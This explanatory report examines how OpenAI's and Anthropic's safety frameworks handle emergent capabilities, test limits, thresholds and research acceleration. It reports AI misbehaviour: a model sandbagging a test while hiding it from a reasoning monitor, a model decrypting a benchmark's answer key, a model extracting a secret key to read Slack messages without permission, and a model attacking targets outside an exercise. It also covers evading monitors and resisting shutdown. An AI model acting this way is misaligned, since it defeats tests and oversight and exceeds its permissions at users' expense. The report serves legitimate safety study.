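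A model could deliberately underperform on a capability test, a risk that OpenAI treats as a Research Category. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can conceal underperformance when told to, but not that it would choose to do so. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that it probably could not reliably detect such an attempt.

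Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model suspected a difficult web-research question came from a benchmark. It worked through a list of known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp as the source, found the encrypted answers online, and wrote a program to decrypt all 1,266 of them.

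Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in its best BrowseComp result. When it reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight, and the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. But the model had shown that it could identify and defeat a test, an ability nobody had designed BrowseComp to measure.

### How far tests understate ability

One reason tests can understate a model's capabilities is that they limit how much computing it may use. Researchers have measured this effect in some detail. Evaluators usually set the limit in tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was making progress.

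AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit has a large effect on models' performance in cybersecurity. The institute measured task length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimated the longest tasks a model could complete 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

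The token limit also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A developer that keeps the same low limit from year to year may therefore miss part of a rapid gain, then be surprised by what its models can do when users give them more tokens.

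The effect varies widely between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared evaluators' usual limits with much higher ones. The higher limits added about 12 percentage points on average in advanced mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. They added only 0.3 points each on a software engineering test, where the usual limits were already high, and a test of medical conversations, where models stopped improving early.

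McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. In half the runs in their main experiment, they told the model after each attempt whether it had succeeded. A hacker can often get this feedback by running an exploit, but a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a step has failed. Extra computing may therefore help less on the biology tests than on the cybersecurity tests. AISI likewise found that it helps most when a model can check its own work.

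A model that runs out of tokens during a task might still have failed with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in a cybersecurity benchmark, but a much larger limit barely improved its success rate. The best way to find out whether the limit is lowering a model's score is to test at several limits and see whether the score is still rising at the highest one.

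Poor tools can also hold a model back. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers gave a coding model only basic tools in its cybersecurity tests, which may have understated its abilities. They still rated its cybersecurity risk "moderate", based partly on those tests. The 2026 studies show that a low score means little without knowing the test conditions, but they do not provide a single correction that developers could apply to every score.

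### Looking for what nobody listed

Better elicitation helps only if a test for the capability exists. To find capabilities that nobody has listed, developers need open-ended methods such as red-teaming, in which people or automated systems search a model for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Some red teams focus on a particular danger, while others explore freely and investigate any unusual behavior.

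Bengio and colleagues see red teaming's flexibility as its main advantage over fixed tests, but warn that red teams can miss important classes of risk. They add that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and which tools the model can use. When a red team finds no risks, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exist, especially if the team had little time or access.

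Developers can also test a model by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra take over each one partway through. A second model simulated the tools' responses, and an automated monitor looked for 11 categories of misbehavior. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

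With this method, testers do not have to invent the situations, so they may see behavior they would not have thought to provoke. But the monitor still works from a list of categories, and it looks for misconduct more than for new skills. The imitation is also imperfect. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

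Monitoring after release covers far more situations than any test, but it reveals a dangerous ability only after users already have it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so the problem might have surfaced only in use. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and its framework commits it to reassess its tests as elicitation techniques improve.

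Outside evaluators can notice things that a developer's tests miss, although limited time and access restrict what they can do. SecureBio tested whether a version of Astra without refusals could evade the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. Astra's average score was 0.728, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. The average alone would not have shown that one of Astra's responses was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both of its criteria, though experts doubted how practical that response was.

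AISI found a much larger change in an ability that could make Astra harder to monitor. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could solve math problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though contamination may have inflated the estimate. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93 percent of samples, up from 48 percent. OpenAI's own tests showed the same trend. The company was still investigating the cause but was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalized the content of the reasoning directly.

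This greater control over written reasoning is a good candidate for an emergent capability in the broad sense, because OpenAI apparently did not aim for it and could not fully explain it. Both organizations detected it because researchers had already worried about it and built tests for it.

Evaluators sometimes test for a behavior only after an incident. After models attacked real open-source software projects during cybersecurity exercises, AISI built a simulation to see whether other models would do the same. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI could not yet tell how much the model's suspicion that the targets were simulated influenced these attacks.

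## How OpenAI sorts capabilities and what each category requires

When testers find a worrying capability, OpenAI can classify it in one of three ways under its Preparedness Framework. Tracked Categories require regular tests and safeguards, and only they have thresholds that can delay a release or stop development. Research Categories are areas that OpenAI studies because they could contribute to severe harm, but they come with only a "potential response". OpenAI handles any other capability outside the framework, through its other policies.

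The current rules are in version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, during the rewrite, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still sorts results by Tracked Category.

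### The five criteria

OpenAI starts with a broad risk assessment that draws on its own research and on advice from academics, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. If the assessment finds a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI checks the risk against five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is a causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
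- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the harm to reach the framework's bar for severe harm.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools from around 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

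A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. One that doesn't may become a Research Category if it could still cause or contribute to severe harm.

The 2021 baseline lets OpenAI count changes that build up gradually. If it compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look too small to count, even after many steps had added up to a large change.

The requirement that a risk be measurable causes more trouble for emergent capabilities. An unfamiliar ability cannot become a Tracked Category until somebody builds a test that links it to severe harm, however dangerous it looks. The criterion is sensible because a company cannot enforce a threshold if it cannot tell when a model has crossed it, but it leaves the least understood dangers with the weakest obligations at first.

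OpenAI also keeps some discretion over whether to classify a capability at all. It says that it treats a capability as Tracked if the risk meets the criteria, but also that it "may decide" to monitor a dangerous capability under either heading. It reviews the Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, so a surprising test result could at least prompt a review.

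### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It supported the first claim by pointing to its definition of severe harm, but did not go through the criteria one by one.

Persuasion meets some of the criteria fairly easily. A model might talk large numbers of people into violence, or out of taking a vaccine during an epidemic, so there is a plausible, though long, path to severe harm. Propaganda is old, but the "net new" criterion takes account of scale and cost, and a model can hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million people. Measurability is harder to establish, because researchers can test whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but that doesn't measure the potential for thousands of deaths. Persuasion also tends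 to work slowly, which gives other people time to respond, although nobody can easily undo the result of an election.

These are fair reasons not to track persuasion, but they do not explain why OpenAI also left it out of the Research Categories, which exist for capabilities that fail some of the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He points out that in 2023 the company described Critical persuasion as content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. His objection is strong for a model that persuasive, but weaker for moderately persuasive models, where rules on use may be enough.

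OpenAI now relies on such rules. It prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It also continues to study how persuasive its models are, but the framework sets no threshold for the results. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. That document partly brings the subject back, with risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

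OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability to the Research Categories rather than dropping it from the framework. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) A nuclear weapon clearly meets the criteria for severe and irreparable harm. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the main difficulty is measuring the risk. The expertise needed to make a working weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialized equipment, which make it less plausible that a model's advice would lead to a weapon.

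In the meantime, OpenAI builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk weapons questions and tests how well the models refuse, so a Research Category can have some protection in practice. The nuclear case also shows that the two labels do not rank capabilities by how dangerous they are. OpenAI has firmer obligations for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons because it can measure hacking ability.

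### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels it had in 2023 because it had not used them in its operations.

| Tracked Category | High | Specific safeguards at High | Critical |
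|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | High-standard security; protection against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | High-standard security; protection against misuse for external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets from a broad goal alone |
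| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI may release a High-capability model only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Security controls must be in place during development, because someone could steal the weights before release. These controls include strict limits on who can access a model, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

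OpenAI also requires protection against misalignment (behavior contrary to what the developer or user intends) before its staff use a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale. A model that could hack well and work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

OpenAI chooses safeguards by listing the ways a release could lead to severe harm and picking protections for each. It then decides how to measure each protection and what result would be good enough. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't do the harm alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions rule the harm out,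 or that overseers and technical restrictions would stop it. OpenAI collects the evidence in a Safeguards Report, where it must also estimate the remaining risk.

This procedure requires OpenAI to explain its reasoning but does not set how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI describes its long tables of possible safeguards as illustrative and tells readers not to treat them as a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly do not specify a level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

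A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For a Critical model in any of the three categories, OpenAI must also stop further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" a Critical standard, and the company decides for itself what that standard should contain. Version 2 has none, because in April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. If OpenAI had a standard ready in advance, the halt rule would never apply, although the safeguards would still have to be sufficient. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on the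 model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

### Judging whether a model speeds up research

The High threshold for self-improvement is particularly hard to apply because it describes a model's effect on an entire research staff. To measure that effect directly, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' output with what they would have produced with 2024 tools. Instead, it tests models on technical tasks, such as debugging experiments, writing fast code for its own hardware and training a small language model.

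In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra below High. One of the company's tests uses 41 bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold and that hard debugging problems remained "not fully solved". Astra also did better than its predecessor at improving the training of a small model, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that it could design and run training at frontier scale.

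In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". The two statements are compatible, since an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer. But the threshold concerns impact, which also depends on how many assistants each researcher has. A researcher running dozens of automated interns day and night may gain as much as one with a single, more experienced assistant. OpenAI could therefore have placed Astra above or below the threshold without contradicting its framework's wording, and outsiders lack the internal data to check its choice.

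The classification changed within eleven weeks. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it rated below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It also rated both models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity.

The new rating added little to what the framework specifically requires. A model rated High in self-improvement needs High-standard security, which a High rating in biology already requires. OpenAI treats the High level of self-improvement mainly as a warning. By the time a model reaches it, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level.

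A model can reach Critical for self-improvement in two ways. One is to act as a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. The other, which it calls a lagging indicator, is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and to sustain that pace for several months. The lag could be serious, because if OpenAI needed three months to confirm that the model had crossed the threshold, it would have advanced about three generations by then.

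### The five Research Categories

For every Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, improving its measurements and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework or internal practice. Each category also has its own potential response.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response | Force |
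|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category; decide later how autonomy should affect deployment | Conditional, and partly postponed |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently on tests than under real conditions | Use a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or assume a cautious upper bound for the score | Binds testing once OpenAI detects the behavior |
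| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Convert the area to a Tracked Category | Promises a new label, with thresholds and safeguards still to come |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage protections | Require safeguards that hold up against the behavior if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category | Conditional |
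| Nuclear and Radiological | Give meaningful help toward a nuclear or radiological threat | Heighten safeguards and consider further actions, in consultation with the US government | Gives a direction but no level or trigger |

The heading "potential response" weakens all five entries, because OpenAI could argue that it never promised to carry any of them out. But some entries are firmly worded. Those for Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards both use the word "require", and both apply as soon as a model is High in any Tracked Category. Astra and both GPT-6.2 models met that condition, so for OpenAI's strongest models these two responses work much like ordinary requirements.

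Neither response applies to a model that is below High in all three Tracked Categories. If a new model were exceptionally good at working alone for weeks but mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research, the framework would require only further research and review from OpenAI. If the Tracked Categories cover every important route to severe harm, OpenAI could reasonably reply that such a model could do little of it. But an emergent capability might open a route that the categories do not cover.

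OpenAI has put off the hardest decisions about Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. It split this area and Long-range Autonomy from the broader "Model Autonomy" category of 2023, and decided that their threat models were not yet mature enough for tracking. If a model then showed that it could copy itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI would convert the area to a Tracked Category, but it would still have to write the thresholds, tests and safeguards when it already had the model.

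The nuclear entry, "heighten safeguards", is similarly vague about how much protection staff should add and which result should prompt them to add it. OpenAI has a good reason for some of this vagueness, since it would need to work out the details with officials who can handle classified information.

All five responses involve more than further research. The second half of the autonomy entry comes closest to research alone, since OpenAI promises there only to make decisions "as this category matures". OpenAI sometimes reports publicly on these areas. The GPT-5.6 system card includes separate updates on sandbagging and undermining safeguards, with sections on outside evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

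### Sandbagging and the Astra card

OpenAI's response to sandbagging is the most concrete of the five, but in Astra's system card, the company doubted that it could reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

That doubt makes both options in the framework difficult. If testers use a method meant to overcome sandbagging, they need a way to show that it worked. An upper bound is easy to calculate for refusals because testers can count them, as OpenAI did in its biology tests, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. If OpenAI treated every wrong answer as a possible deception, the upper bound would always be 100 percent, making the test useless.

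OpenAI writes in the card that it is tracking how well it can monitor its models and "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit in that pledge but says it will share more about its approach in the coming months. It also stresses the need for ways to audit a model other than reading its written reasoning. These steps could make sandbagging easier to detect in future, but they do not correct a test score that a model may already have lowered.

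OpenAI could argue that its framework did not yet require a response, because OpenAI counts a model as sandbagging only if it has the propensity as well as the ability, and Astra had shown only the ability. Hidden skill could still have changed Astra's ratings in biology and self-improvement, where OpenAI placed it below the next threshold, though not its cybersecurity rating, which was already the highest.

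### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards, and recommends what to do. It may endorse a release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. It also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any decision on which the group must take a position. Leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation.

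The board of directors oversees leadership through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and can report suspected violations.

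The advisory group also reviews any proposed change to the framework, including its categories, and leadership decides whether to adopt it. OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year. Version 2 keeps a fast track for urgent risks, in which the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. It still does not require a release to wait for the outcome.

In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a *Financial Times* report, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that in July it had disbanded the preparedness team behind this process. OpenAI said that the team remained.

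### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. For example, someone whose request OpenAI refuses could use the other developer's model.

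To use this marginal-risk clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other release has happened, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Public acknowledgment is probably the most useful condition, because it would let outsiders see the change and challenge it. The condition about overall risk is weaker. Once a competitor has made a dangerous capability widely available, one more source of it may seem to add little risk, and every company could make the same argument. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the competitor, but if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still meet this requirement.

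Even outside this clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, along with the capability of OpenAI's model, the threat model and the safeguards themselves, when it judges whether those safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not specify how much a competitor's release can influence that judgment before OpenAI has to announce an adjustment. OpenAI based its public argument for releasing Astra on the strength of its own safeguards.

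## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others treat capabilities without a set threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic kept a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" but had no thresholds or fixed safeguards, roughly equivalent to OpenAI's Research Categories. It now relies mainly on regular public risk reports. Google DeepMind has instead added a tier of thresholds below its main ones.

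### Anthropic's investigation list

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed one capability without a set threshold, cyber operations, which meant the ability to greatly strengthen or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was not yet clear what level of capability should count as a threshold or which safeguards would suit it. It also thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary by the time a model reached such a level, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities.

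Anthropic aimed to settle the threshold and safeguards in a later version of its policy but set no date. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving users access in stages.

Claude Mythos Preview improved at repairing security flaws as well as exploiting them, so it can also help defenders. But defenders need time to repair flaws, and attackers can use the same model in the meantime.

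Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though Mythos Preview is good at developing exploits. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and handles other harms elsewhere, including in its usage rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds it odd to leave them out.

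An earlier case supports Anthropic's caution about setting thresholds too soon. Its first policy included a threshold for autonomous replication, partly to have something in place while the company learned more about the threat. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not justify stricter safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards.

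### What version 3 changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all kept the company's promise to pause if its protections fell behind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's reason was that no single company controls the overall risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

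The current policy has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
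| New chemical or biological weapons: the model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
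| Automated research: AI fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves |

Anthropic does not promise to unilaterally follow the recommendations in the right-hand column. It also does not list particular safeguards, because it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to ask developers for a convincing argument that their models are safe, but concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as convincing.

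Anthropic's old policy had a prepared response for each capability with a threshold, but none for cyber operations. Under the new policy, even a capability with a threshold may lead only to a plan and a published assessment, which makes the thresholds more like flags for attention. The weapons thresholds are firmer than the others because Anthropic already has protections in place for them and promises to keep those protections at least as strong.

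Anthropic sets out many of its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The goals can therefore lead to work on safety, but Anthropic can miss one without having to hold back a model.

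One of Anthropic's thresholds also covers more than the company tests. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which rapid automated research could threaten international security. For now, it evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit current models. A model that became unexpectedly good at designing weapons could therefore reach the threshold as written without any planned test to detect it.

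### How the Risk Reports work

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and any internally used model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model significantly increases either of those risks.

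Each report describes how Anthropic decides which catastrophic risks to assess, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports must cover at least the four threat models in the policy, so Anthropic can add an unfamiliar danger without first writing a threshold for it. The policy does not require any particular safeguard against a danger added this way.

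The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and any decisions that follow. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors already impose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic may remove sensitive material from the public version of the report but must disclose each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the full report. An outside organization must review it if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the redactions are so extensive that public readers cannot judge the risk. The trust can also request an outside review at any time.

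The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, shows that the process can uncover problems. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months, and revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons as a result. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated.

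### Defining a dramatic acceleration

The use of AI to speed up AI research has become the hardest case for Anthropic's policy. It could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, including ones that nobody has listed.

Anthropic first set a threshold for automating AI research in October 2024. In March 2025, it split this into two thresholds, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

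Under version 3.4, a model can meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
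- It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

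Anthropic revised the definition again in July to cover a case in which AI helps a great deal but other sources of progress slow down. Suppose slower growth in computing power halved the rate of progress, and AI assistance then doubled it. Research would go twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the trend might continue at the same pace.

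This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a feedback loop, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next. But it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

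METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

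METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's baseline rate is a ninefold gain per year, so a year's gain would be about 17-fold at 1.3 times that rate, 81-fold at twice the rate, and 729-fold at three times.

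Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| METR's measure | Rate compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range of estimates with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when the index includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

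METR offered two explanations for the lower estimate in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the index containing every company's models would understate Anthropic's progress.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica notes, however, that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may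 not apply to messier work.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence on AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable because spreading methods for faster AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

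Unreleased models make outside checking harder still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The scores of internal models make that explanation much less plausible. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors.)

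### What the August report understated

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had made its research considerably faster, but had not doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

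METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-times speed-up. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two rather than below two. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was.

The August figure also used a different baseline from METR's later estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR's main estimate compares recent progress with past progress. Only METR's comparison shows whether the overall pace has doubled, which the July policy requires.

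In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

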